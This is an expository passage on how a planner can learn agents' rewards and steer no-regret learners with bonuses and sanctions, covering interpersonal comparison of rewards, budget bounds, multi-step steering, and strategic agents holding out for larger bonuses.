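A planner who sees only actions can find out how large a bonus each agent needs. Raising the bonus until behaviour changes can overestimate that amount, because a no-regret learner responds to its whole history. It may keep defecting under a sufficient bonus because defection earned it more in the past. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for any no-regret learner.

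Their planner tries to make the agent indifferent between its actions. It first offers a payment of 1 for every action. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action the agent chose and raises the others, keeping the sum constant. This amounts to a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to increase its total reward and the planner tries to reduce it. The planner's average payments approach the amounts that exactly offset the agent's preferences.

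The method requires each agent's own rewards to be between 0 and 1, so this example divides the Prisoner's Dilemma rewards by 4. Against a cooperator, defecting then gives 1 and cooperating gives 0.75. With a step size of 0.1, each defection moves 0.05 from the payment for defecting to the payment for cooperating. After three defections, the payments are 0.85 for defecting and 1.15 for cooperating, and cooperating gives a slightly higher total reward. The agent may take a while to respond, so the payments swing back and forth, but their averages approach 0.875 and 1.125. The difference of 0.25 corresponds to the greed of 1 in the original game, divided by 4.

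This works only if the partner keeps cooperating. The planner sends the partner a signal to cooperate and pays it 2 for doing so, which is more than it could gain by defecting. A second trial with a signal to defect reveals the agent's fear. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent has no regret for each signal taken separately, so the signals also keep the trials separate. Without them, an agent's experience in one trial could make its behaviour in the next uninformative.

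The method measures rewards in units of the planner's payments. An agent that values each unit of payment at only half a unit of its own reward needs twice the difference in payments to be indifferent. The planner therefore learns the threshold c/w and can set the right bonus without assuming that agents respond alike. This does not settle whether the planner may add up the agents' rewards.

Learning everything this way is slow and costly. The planner needs a separate trial for each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions, which means 4 trials for two agents with two actions each and 5,120 for ten. Zhang and colleagues prove that every method needs a number of rounds that grows at least roughly in line with the number of combinations. Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payments come to about 12 per round in the original units,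 six times as much as simply giving both agents a sufficient bonus.

A planner also can't learn everything about an agent's rewards from how it responds to payments. The agent's choices depend only on the differences in reward between its own actions, so they don't show how much it benefits from its partner's cooperation. Suppose an agent that cooperates lowers its own reward by 1, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but does nothing for its partner. Greed and fear are both 1 in either game, so agents respond to payments in exactly the same way. Yet each act of cooperation raises welfare by 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and lowers it by 1 in the other game. The planner has to learn from some other source whether cooperation is worth paying for.

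Once the planner has learned enough, it can calculate which behaviour gives it the best result after payments and steer the agents towards it, adding a small extra payment to cover errors in its estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving this bound takes sixteen times as many rounds. They assume that the agents' own rewards stay the same. If those rewards drift, as in the experiments by Altmann and colleagues, the planner has to keep paying to update its estimates.

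## Whether agents' rewards can be added up

Measuring social welfare by the sum of the agents' own rewards assumes that one unit of reward is equally good for every agent. This assumption, called comparability of welfare, can fail even when all agents respond alike to a bonus. A planner can therefore know exactly how large a bonus each agent needs and still not know which outcome to aim for.

Suppose agents A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and A's owner multiplies all of A's rewards by ten. A still does better by defecting, whatever B does, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. If A is a gradient learner, its steps become ten times as large but keep the same direction. But ranking the outcomes by the sum of both agents' rewards now gives a different order.

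| Outcome | Original rewards (A, B) | Sum | Rewards after the change (A, B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 6 | 30, 3 | 33 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4, 0 | 4 | 40, 0 | 40 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 4 | 4 | 0, 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2 | 10, 1 | 11 |

The sum of rewards is now greatest when A exploits B by defecting while B cooperates. In the original game, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. After the change, cooperating lowers A's reward by 10 and still raises B's by only 3, so a planner that maximises the sum would reward B for cooperating and let A defect.

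If A's owner starts measuring A's reward in units a tenth the size, what A gives up by cooperating (c) and the value it places on a unit of bonus (w) both grow tenfold. The smallest bonus that gets A to cooperate, c/w, stays the same, so the planner can't detect the change by offering the agents bonuses and watching how they respond.

### What a sum requires

Social choice theory studies how to combine the preferences of individuals into one ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen extended the theory in 1970 by specifying which changes to the numbers leave their information intact. If Wᵢ is the reward of agent i, a ranking by sums stays the same under any change of the form

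Wᵢ* = aWᵢ + bᵢ

as long as a is positive and the same for all agents. The constants bᵢ can differ. A sum therefore requires a common unit but no common zero. Adding 10 to all of A's original rewards, for example, raises every sum in the table by 10 and leaves their order unchanged.

The zero point of an agent's reward scale matters when the number of agents can change. If a planner admits an agent to a marketplace whenever doing so raises the total reward, adding 10 to each of that agent's rewards could get it admitted.

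It is easy to find a unit for measuring a single agent's rewards. An agent that maximises expected reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma is indifferent between a certain reward of 3 and a gamble that gives 4 with probability three quarters and 0 otherwise. This shows that the step from 0 to 3 is three times as large for this agent as the step from 3 to 4, but not how large either step is compared with another agent's.

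Sen proved that if rewards can't be compared between agents and there are more than two outcomes, no rule for ranking the outcomes meets all of the following conditions. The rule must work whatever the agents' rewards are, and its ranking must be complete and free of cycles. It must put one outcome above another if every agent does better in it. The order of two outcomes must depend only on the rewards in those two, and no single agent may dictate the ranking. Ranking outcomes by the sum of the agents' rewards meets all these conditions if the rewards have a common unit.

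### Robbins and Harsanyi

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that science can supply such a unit. He was disputing the argument that an extra pound means less to the rich than to the poor, so that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Observers who disagree about which of two goods A prefers can ask A or watch what A chooses, but neither test can show whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Robbins imagined someone claiming that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one, a claim that others could call hateful but couldn't prove wrong.

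Robbins was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he considered this a convention rather than a finding. In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997), he said the dispute had very slight practical implications.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that comparing different people's satisfaction is meaningful even though the comparisons will sometimes be wrong. Someone with a spare concert ticket makes such a comparison when asking which friend would enjoy the concert most. Harsanyi assumes that a person's satisfaction depends on their circumstances and on characteristics such as upbringing and education, and that the psychological laws connecting these are the same for everyone. Comparing two people then means estimating those laws, and errors are especially likely across cultures. Harsanyi concedes that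 some comparisons may be impossible, such as judging how much others enjoy an obscure kind of art that the observer does not enjoy.

Harsanyi's argument works for a city that compares drivers, because drivers are people. It is much weaker for software agents, since no shared psychology connects the numbers that two owners write into their programs. The philosopher Jacob Nebel distinguishes real changes in well-being from changes in the unit of measurement. A tenfold increase in A's rewards could mean that its owner now counts in cents instead of ten-cent coins, or that A has switched from carrying parcels to carrying blood to hospitals. A's behaviour may be the same in both cases, so the planner has to find out what A's work is for.

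A rough comparison of the agents' rewards is often enough to identify the outcome with the greatest sum. Suppose one unit of A's reward is worth k units of B's. Mutual cooperation has the greatest sum in the Prisoner's Dilemma if k is between 1/3 and 3, and in Chicken if k is between 1/2 and 2. In Stag Hunt, it has the greatest sum for any positive k, because both agents get their highest possible reward.

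### Choosing a unit

Money is an obvious unit for adding up rewards, since a planner can often find out what an agent would pay, but it gives more weight to agents who value money less. Suppose a city can give one of two drivers access to a fast road, which would save A 20 minutes and B an hour. One unit of money is worth half a minute to A and two minutes to B, so A would pay up to 40 units and B up to 30. A planner that adds up money gives the road to A, although B would save three times as much time.

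As with tolls, whether this is unfair depends on why A values money less. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes commuters who can take a taxi, which costs 20 units of money and takes 10 units of time, or a train, which costs 5 and takes 30. A commuter who travels alone and considers only money and time should take the taxi if a unit of time is worth more than 0.75 units of money to them. An observer can't tell from this choice whether the commuter is rich or in a hurry.

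The problem disappears if A actually pays B. Suppose B has the place on the fast road and A buys it for 35. A pays 5 less than the place is worth to A, and B receives money worth 70 minutes for giving up 60. Both are better off, so nobody needs to compare A's gain with B's. If the city instead reassigns the place without payment because A could have compensated B, it still has to justify B's loss.

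A planner could instead normalise the rewards, for example by setting each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Multiplying A's rewards by ten then has no effect. But this gives an agent with little at stake the same weight as one with a great deal at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia article mentions a similar objection for people, that it may be unfair to count a modest person's satisfaction with cheap food as equal to that of someone satisfied only by caviar.

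Normalised values also depend on outcomes that nobody wants. Suppose A and B both want to cross a junction first, and each gets 10 for going first and 0 for going second. After normalisation, the sum is 1 whoever goes first. Now suppose a breakdown is also possible, in which A gets 0 and B gets −90. On B's new scale, going second is worth 0.9 and going first is worth 1. The sum is then 1.9 if A goes first and 1 if B does. The sum now favours A going first, although neither agent's rewards for crossing have changed. This violates Sen's condition that the order of two outcomes should depend only on the rewards in those two.

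The remaining option is for the designer to decide how to compare agents' rewards. A firm that trains all its delivery agents can measure their rewards in parcels delivered, and a city can count every driver's minutes equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, measures based on resources may allow comparisons that are less morally problematic than those based on satisfied desires. But resource measures can still miss what matters to people, such as the difference between being late for dinner and late for surgery.

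Designers can also state the weights openly. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study how to train one language model on feedback from groups that disagree. They estimate each group's rewards from data but take the groups' weights as given. This is consistent with Robbins's view, since the weights reflect a value judgement that can't be derived from the data.

### Aims that need other comparisons

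A planner's least demanding alternative to maximising a sum is to look for Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Pareto improvement because each agent's reward rises from 1 to 3, and this remains true in any units. But many outcomes can't be ranked this way. In Chicken, moving from exploitation to mutual cooperation raises the sum from 5.5 to 6 but lowers the exploiter's reward by 0.5. In the Coin Game run, too, the sum was higher even though one agent did worse than if both had grabbed every coin.

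Another aim is to make the worst-off agent as well off as possible, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. As Harsanyi points out, this requires comparing levels of welfare, whereas a sum requires comparing differences. The planner's choice therefore depends on where zero is set on each agent's reward scale. If A's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma all rise by 10, mutual cooperation gives A 13 and B 3, while B exploiting A gives A 10 and B 4. B is worse off than A in both cases but gets more by exploiting A, so the planner would let B do so.

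A planner can also maximise the product of the agents' gains over a baseline d, which is what each would get without an agreement:

(W_A − d_A) × (W_B − d_B)

The Nash bargaining solution considers only outcomes in which neither agent falls below its baseline, and picks the one with the largest product of the two agents' gains over their baselines. Multiplying A's rewards by ten multiplies every product by ten, and adding a constant to A's rewards shifts A's baseline by the same amount, so neither change affects the ranking of outcomes.

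The table shows which outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma each aim favours, with mutual defection as the baseline for the product.

| Aim | Original rewards | A's rewards times ten | A's rewards plus ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest sum | Both cooperate | A exploits B | Both cooperate |
| Best result for the worst-off | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | B exploits A |
| Greatest product of gains | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

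Multiplying one agent's rewards can also mislead a planner that considers only the worst-off agent. In Chicken, if A's rewards are multiplied by ten, the lower of the two agents' rewards is 3 under mutual cooperation but 3.5 when B exploits A, so the planner would prefer that B exploit A.

Maximising the product of rewards or the reward of the worst-off also takes account of how rewards are distributed. Zhong and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three options. One group values the options at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other at 0, 0.5 and 1. The values for each option add up to 1, so a planner that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer the second option, the compromise. The compromise has a product of 0.25 and a lower value of 0.5, while both figures are 0 for the other options.

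Using the product avoids comparing rewards between agents, but the planner has to choose a baseline. Garrido-Merchán notes that designers usually leave this baseline implicit. In Chicken, if the baseline is mutual defection, the product is 4 for mutual cooperation and 2.5 for exploitation, so the planner should aim for cooperation. But without a planner, gradient learners tend to end up with one exploiting the other. If that outcome is the baseline, mutual cooperation would make the exploiter worse off, so the planner has to leave the outcome unchanged.

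How an agent's reward grows with its share also affects the result. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents divide a pie, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One values a share x at x, and the other is risk-averse and values a share y at √y. The product of their values, x√(1 − x), is greatest at x = 2/3, so the risk-averse agent gets a third of the pie.

### When agents can't learn to maximise the sum

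Even when rewards share a common unit, agents that all try to maximise their sum may fail to do so. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) tested this in InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over 100 years of climate risk. Companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing that risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. In the original settings, even very strong incentives to support climate-friendly companies made little difference to the outcome. The researchers therefore multiplied by 70 the parameter for how strongly spending reduces climate risk, which turned the simulation into a clear social dilemma.

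They then trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave every agent the sum of all rewards. They began with one company and one investor, then added more of each while keeping the total starting capital the same. With more than two companies and two investors, the agents no longer found the policies that maximise total wealth. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the learning rule that Piche and colleagues used on language models, reached high total wealth in groups of up to ten.

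Here the agents failed to maximise the sum of their rewards, which isn't evidence against adding rewards. The rewards were all amounts of capital, so they had a common unit, and Advantage Alignment showed that a higher total was achievable. If the problem had been that the rewards weren't comparable, the agents could have maximised the sum and still produced a bad outcome, for example by enriching one company at everyone else's expense.

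Duque and colleagues suspect the cause is credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's actions changed the total. Suppose each agent adds either 0 or 2 to the total with equal probability, independently of the others. With two agents, the other agent adds a variance of 1 to the total. With ten agents, the other nine add a variance of 9, so an agent needs about nine times as many episodes to measure its own effect equally well.

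The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because the two methods differed in more than the learning rule. The Advantage Alignment agents shared one set of parameters among all companies and another among all investors, while the PPO agents each had their own. The team chose the better arrangement for each method. A version of PPO that used information about the whole group during training, which should make credit assignment easier, also failed in the default setting of five companies and three investors.

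If credit assignment is the cause, a developer can address it without changing the aim. Garrido-Merchán lists the difference reward, which gives each agent the total minus what the total would have been without that agent. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so the action that maximises the total also maximises the difference. In the example with ten agents, the subtraction removes all the noise from the other nine. The developer has to calculate what would have happened without each agent, which is easy in this example but much harder when one company's spending changes the climate for all the others.

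## How much a planner must spend to keep a policy going

Once a planner has chosen an outcome, it has to get the agents there and keep them there. Oesterle's second objection is that this takes more resources than many planners have. That depends partly on whether one counts promised or realised payments. A promised payment is what the planner offers for a combination of actions, and a realised payment is what it hands over once the agents have acted. The two can differ greatly, because the planner pays nothing for combinations that never occur. It also matters whether a limit applies to each round or to the whole life of the scheme. A planner with a total budget of a million units could pay two agents 1 unit each for only half a million rounds.

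### Promises that never fall due

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study a planner that can influence agents only by promising payments, which the agents believe it will make. It sees what everyone does but can't forbid actions or collect fines. In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast machine gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same machine, each gets half of what it would get alone. The planner wants them on different machines, so it promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast machine, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one.

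Agent 1 now does better on the fast machine whatever agent 2 does. It gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 is also on the fast machine, and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 is on the slow one. Agent 2 always does better on the slow machine, where it gets 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 is on the fast machine and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 is on the slow one. So agent 1 chooses the fast machine, agent 2 chooses the slow one, and the planner pays nothing. Smaller promises would also have worked, just over 1 for agent 1 and just over 4 for agent 2. But the agents must believe that the planner could pay, so a planner with no money may not be able to use such promises.

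Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. They prove that the lowest realised cost of bringing about a combination of actions z is

k(z) = Σᵢ (agent i's best reward when the others play z − agent i's reward in z)

Each term is what one agent could gain by deviating alone. The cost is zero exactly when the policy is an equilibrium, since that is when no agent can gain this way.

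For mutual cooperation in the three small games, each agent's term is its greed, or zero if greed is negative. Fear matters only when the partner defects, so it doesn't add to the term, but the planner must still promise enough to cover it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner promises 1 for cooperating with a cooperator and slightly more than 1 for cooperating with a defector. Once both agents cooperate, it gives each of them 1 in every round. In Stag Hunt, it only has to promise a reward to a lone cooperator, and it gives nothing once both cooperate.

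In Chicken, sustaining mutual cooperation costs the planner 0.5 per agent, but it can get most of the benefit for free by giving private recommendations. Suppose it recommends mutual cooperation half the time, and each of the two outcomes in which one agent exploits the other a quarter of the time. An agent told to cooperate knows that its partner will cooperate with probability two-thirds, which makes it indifferent between cooperating and defecting. An agent told to defect knows that its partner will cooperate, so it gains by defecting. This scheme is a correlated equilibrium, which means that no agent can gain by ignoring its recommendation if the others follow theirs. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that a planner can bring about any correlated equilibrium at no realised cost, and Zhang and colleagues prove the converse, that only correlated equilibria can be brought about at no realised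 cost.

| Game | Highest welfare without lasting payments | Welfare from mutual cooperation | Lasting payment for mutual cooperation, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Chicken | 5.75 | 6 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 6 | 6 | 0 |

A planner that counts every unit it pays as a loss should therefore pay for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where spending 2 yields an improvement of 4, but not in Chicken, where spending 1 yields an improvement of only 0.25.

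These prices are easy to calculate for a single target. Finding the cheapest promises that lead to any one of several acceptable outcomes, however, is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient general method for it would also solve a large class of difficult problems.

### Steering agents that are still learning

Learning agents try dominated actions before they learn to avoid them, and whenever one agent strays from the target, the planner owes the others a payment. A learner may also settle on an alternative that is exactly as good as the target. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* adapts the promised payments to deal with both problems.

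The method scales all own rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The planner chooses a target equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If fⱼ is the probability that agent j plays its part of the target, the planner pays agent i

pᵢ = fᵢ × (α + 1 − the product of fⱼ over all other agents j)

When agents don't randomise, the planner pays agent i α if everyone follows the target, 1 + α if agent i follows it but someone else doesn't, and nothing if agent i deviates. The small amount α breaks ties in favour of the target. The extra 1 covers whatever an agent might lose because others deviate, since its own rewards differ by at most 1.

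With these payments, following the target is better than any other action by at least α in every round. An agent that deviates k times therefore has a regret of at least α × k, so a limit on its regret also limits how often it can deviate. A large α makes deviations rare, but the planner has to pay it in every round. If α is small, the agents deviate more often and the planner has to compensate their partners.

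To find the best compromise, let R(T) be the bound on each agent's regret over T rounds, let n be the number of agents, and let

ε = 4nR(T)/T

(Here R(T) uses a scale on which total rewards, including payments, run from 0 to 1. The factor of 4 is more than enough to convert it back.) The average payment to each agent is then at most α + ε/α. This bound is smallest when α = √ε, where it equals 2√ε. The share of rounds in which any agent deviates is then at most √ε. For a typical no-regret learner, R(T) grows as the square root of T, so both bounds shrink towards zero as T grows.

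In Stag Hunt, dividing all rewards by 3 brings them into the required range. The table shows the guarantees for two agents whose regret is at most √T.

| Rounds | α | Average payment per agent, at most | Total payment per agent, at most | Rounds with a deviation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.089 | 0.18 | 179,000 | 8.9% |
| 100 million | 0.028 | 0.057 | 5.7 million | 2.8% |

With a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the average payment falls to about a third, but the bound on the total grows 32-fold.

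Much of this expense comes from using a formula that works for every game. In Stag Hunt, an agent whose partner cooperates already does better by cooperating, so the planner needn't pay α at all. Suppose it pays only lone cooperators, at 2/3 on the new scale. Cooperating is then better by 1/3 whatever the partner does. With the same allowance for regret, each agent can defect at most 12,000 times in a million rounds, so the planner pays each at most 8,000 in total instead of 179,000. This total still grows, but only as the square root of the number of rounds.

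### Why a fixed fund isn't enough

Some growth in the planner's total spending is unavoidable if the planner knows only that the agents are no-regret learners. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* proves this with a two-agent game that has one equilibrium where both play A and another where both play B. The planner wants B, but has to pay an agent more than half a unit to draw it away from A while its partner still plays A.

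Suppose the planner has 100 units. For the first 10,000 rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game with that round's payments included. After that, they play A whenever A is an equilibrium under the payments on offer. When it isn't, they choose actions for which the planner owes more than half a unit. The planner can afford this at most 200 times, so the agents play A in all the other later rounds. The rounds in which they don't play A may add to their regret, but so few rounds, coming after the first 10,000, keep it within the limit that the proof allows. A larger fund only delays the point at which the agents settle on A.

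The agents in this proof are a worst case, constructed to drain the planner's budget, and they behave much like agents who deliberately hold out for payment. Governing ordinary gradient learners can require much less spending. Baumann and colleagues trained such learners in Stag Hunt, and they kept cooperating after the planner was removed, so a finite total was enough. A planner that doesn't know how its agents learn can't count on cooperation continuing without further payment.

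In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even the average payment can't shrink to zero. Without payments, an agent that cooperates in a share c of the rounds has an average regret of c per round, so the planner must pay it at least c per round on average for that regret to vanish. A planner that wants 95% cooperation and can only pay bonuses must therefore pay each agent an average of at least 0.95 per round in the long run, whatever formula it uses.

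Giving agents information doesn't always remove the need for these payments. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) study two agents who decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The planner knows the conditions and can send a public signal about them. It wants both agents to invest, whether or not that is an equilibrium. They prove that in some versions of the game, the planner can't achieve this with signals, with payments whose average shrinks to zero, or with both together, and must pay at least a constant amount per round on average.

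Zhang and colleagues allow such lasting payments and ask how well a planner can do after subtracting them. They prove that the limit is the best correlated equilibrium with payments, in which the planner recommends actions and pays agents just enough to follow them. Against some no-regret learners, even a planner that knows all the agents' rewards can't do better in the long run. If the planner cares about social welfare minus its spending, this limit is 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 5.75 in Chicken and 6 in Stag Hunt.

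A planner that must first learn the agents' rewards also has to make payments while learning. Zhang and colleagues construct a game with an extra agent whose usual action sets everyone else's reward to zero. The planner can learn about the others only in rounds when it pays this agent at least one unit to do something else.

### When the planner sees only what happened

The planner sees every agent's choice in a one-step game, but in a task with several steps it usually sees only the path the agents took, not what they would have done elsewhere. This can force it to promise very large payments, even if it rarely has to make them.

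*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* uses a Stag Hunt with many hunters to demonstrate the problem. With ten hunters, chance picks one of eleven situations with equal probability. In ten of them, one hunter chooses alone and gets 0.5 for a hare and nothing for a stag. In the eleventh, all ten choose in turn, starting with a random hunter. If they all choose the stag, each gets 1, but as soon as one chooses a hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets nothing. The hunters can't tell which situation they are in. All choosing the stag is one equilibrium, and all choosing the hare is another.

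Suppose all the hunters currently choose the hare. To make one switch, the planner could pay it for choosing the stag when it is alone. But hunters also choose the stag when alone in the good equilibrium, so these payments would never end. The planner could instead promise to pay a hunter that starts the joint hunt by choosing the stag if the next hunter then chooses a hare. Once everyone had switched, this payment would never be due. But before then it would be due only once in 110 rounds, while the hunter would lose 0.5 once in 11 rounds by giving up the hare. The promised payment therefore has to exceed 5, which is five times the highest reward the game itself gives. With 100 hunters, it has to exceed 50. For any limit on the payment per round, there is a game in which steering fails.

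If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, steering becomes possible again, but the guarantees are weaker. The planner pays everyone a small amount when all have followed the target, and otherwise pays a large amount to those who followed it. The table assumes that regret grows as √T.

| Planner's situation | Bound on the average payment shrinks as | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
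| Sees complete policies and knows the target | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Sees complete policies and computes the target while steering | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| Sees only the actual play and knows the target | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, resolved an open question by showing that a planner can compute the target while seeing only the actual play. Their planner starts without knowing the agents' rewards. It learns them from the agents' responses to payments, calculates the best equilibrium and steers towards it, all in the same run. The average payment again shrinks at a rate of about T^(−1/8), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their method, like that of Zhang and colleagues, requires agents to learn separately for each signal the planner sends.

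Taken literally, the guarantee for the case with a known target is of little practical use. In a task with four possible endings, the bound on the average payment is still 1.6 after a hundred million rounds, which is more than the highest reward an agent can earn without the payments. It falls below 0.1 only after about 4 × 10¹⁷ rounds. In most experiments on card games and similar test problems, however, payments capped at 8 or less were enough to bring the agents exactly to the target. These results suggest that the theorem greatly overstates what a planner typically has to pay, though they may not carry over to other learners because the agents used an algorithm developed for poker.

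### Spreading a budget over many steps

A planner may also want to guide a single agent through a long task. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a navigation app whose operator wants drivers to explore little-used roads. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a Markov game with one agent.) The planner has its own reward and a limited budget, which it can divide into bonuses for particular actions in particular states. The agent then picks the policy that is best for itself.

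With only one agent, there is no partner whose good behaviour keeps a promise from falling due. If the planner wants an action that the agent would not have chosen, it has to pay for it whenever the agent gets there. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's expected own reward if it takes action a in state s and afterwards does whatever suits it best. If a\* is the action it would choose unaided, the smallest bonus that makes it willing to take a′ is

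b(s, a′) = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, a′)

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the planner uses the smallest bonuses that work, this bonus doesn't depend on what the planner offers later in the task. Suppose a courier's favourite route is worth 10 to it. Taking a quiet road instead is worth 8 if it can then park where it likes, and 7 if it parks far away. The planner wants the quiet road and the distant parking space. A bonus of 1 for the parking space raises the value of the quiet road back to 8, and a bonus of 2 for taking that road raises it to 10, which is what the courier would get without the planner. The parking bonus only restores the value the quiet road already had, so it doesn't change the bonus needed for taking that road.

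If the result of every action is certain, the planner can therefore bring about any path on which the agent loses no more than the budget compared with its favourite path. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's favourite path gives it 8 and the planner 2. A second path gives them 7 and 3.5, and a third gives them 6 and 5. The planner can bring about the second path with a budget of 1 and the third with a budget of 2.

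The choice gets harder when the states the agent reaches depend on chance. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face either of two situations, and the planner has 5 units of bonus to divide between them. In the first, a bonus of 1 induces an action worth 2 to the planner. In the second, a bonus of 5 induces an action worth 8. The first bonus yields more per unit, but it leaves only 4 units, too few for the second. With many such situations, this is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Ben-Porat and colleagues use it to prove that dividing a budget optimally is NP-hard.

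They also give efficient methods for two types of task. The first is for tasks that branch like a tree, with only one way to reach each state. Here the planner can match the best possible result by exceeding its budget by a small percentage, such as 1%, though the calculation takes longer as the excess gets smaller. The second method is for tasks with a fixed number of steps in which the result of each action is certain. It finds the best bonuses exactly if all rewards are multiples of some small unit. Otherwise it rounds the rewards, and the extra budget and the planner's loss are each at most the unit times the number of steps, or 0.05 for a five-step task with a unit of 0.01.

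The budget in these results limits the sum of all promised bonuses, including those for states that the agent never reaches. This sum can be much larger than what the planner spends. With ten equally likely situations and a bonus of 1 in each, the promises add up to 10, but the planner pays only 1 each time the agent does the task. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that their methods also work with a limit on the payments actually made.

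### Threats cost little if they work

Monderer and Tennenholtz rule out fines, which is why cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma costs their planner 2 per round. A planner that can impose sanctions pays nothing for them when everyone complies. Suppose it imposes a sanction of 2 for each defection and must spend as much as the agent loses. Defecting then leaves an agent 1 worse off than cooperating would, whatever its partner does. If an agent's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, it can defect at most 1,000 times, so sanctioning it costs the planner at most 2,000. Achieving the same amount of cooperation with bonuses would cost nearly a million per agent.

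A planner can therefore use threats, but not bonuses, to hold agents at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium while average payments shrink to zero. But the planner has to remain able to carry out the threats, as Baumann and colleagues showed when they switched off their planner and cooperation collapsed.

The planner also has to keep monitoring the agents. If checking one action costs 0.2, checking every action costs 200,000 per agent over a million rounds. If the planner checks a random quarter of actions and raises the sanction to 8, the expected sanction for a defection is still 2, and monitoring costs 50,000 per agent. That is 25 times the most the planner would expect to spend on sanctions. Bonuses require monitoring too, since the planner has to know who has earned them.

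Oesterle points out that sanctions are useless against agents that don't react to them. An agent that defects in every round regardless of sanctions would also cost this planner 2 per round, as much as bonuses for both agents, without ever cooperating.

A planner therefore doesn't need unlimited means, but it often needs an income rather than a fixed fund. If the target is already an equilibrium, the income needed per round can shrink towards zero. Otherwise, the planner needs either enough income to offset each agent's gain from deviating, or the power to punish and the money to keep monitoring. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a flat fee on the agents could supply this income, since they gain more from cooperating than the bonus costs. Oesterle's objection is strongest against a planner that can't collect fees or fines and has no other income. Such a planner can offer agents good equilibria they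 have overlooked, but it can't keep them cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma once its money runs out.

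## How a strategic agent gains by anticipating the planner

Oesterle's third objection concerns agents that foresee how the planner will revise its bonuses and act to influence the revision. An agent exploits the planner, in this sense, when it gives up reward now to get larger bonuses or smaller sanctions later. An agent that cooperates only to earn bonuses is not exploiting the planner, since the scheme intends that response. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour, in which an agent that looks ahead may choose an inferior action today to mislead the planner's learning algorithm.

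One way to tell exploitation from an ordinary response is to imagine that the planner freezes all its bonuses and sanctions at their current values. An agent that merely responds to them would behave as before, but one that was refusing a bonus of 1.1 in the hope of getting 1.6 would accept it at once.

This definition leaves out some behaviour that planners also dislike. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews research on people who adapt to a decision rule. Some only game the rule, for example by opening extra credit accounts before applying for a loan, while others improve, for example by studying harder for an admissions test. Both groups respond to a fixed rule, so neither exploits the planner in the sense used here.

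It also leaves out that no-regret learners may take a while to accept a sufficient bonus even when they aren't acting strategically. A planner that sees a refusal therefore can't tell whether the agent is holding out, is still learning, or needs a larger bonus.

### Holding out for a larger bonus

Suppose complying reduces an agent's reward by 1 per round and the scheme lasts 20 rounds. The planner doesn't know the size of this reduction, so it starts with a bonus of 0, raises it by 0.5 after each refusal and leaves it unchanged once the agent complies. A myopic agent refuses bonuses of 0, 0.5 and 1 because none would leave it better off. From round 4 it complies for a bonus of 1.5, for a net gain of 0.5 in each of 17 rounds, or 8.5 in total.

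In each round, a strategic agent compares what it would lose by refusing once more with what it would gain in later rounds. In round 4, it loses 0.5 by refusing but gains 0.5 in each of the 16 remaining rounds, a total of 8. In round 11, it loses 4 and gains 4.5. In round 12, it would lose 4.5 and gain only 4, so it complies.

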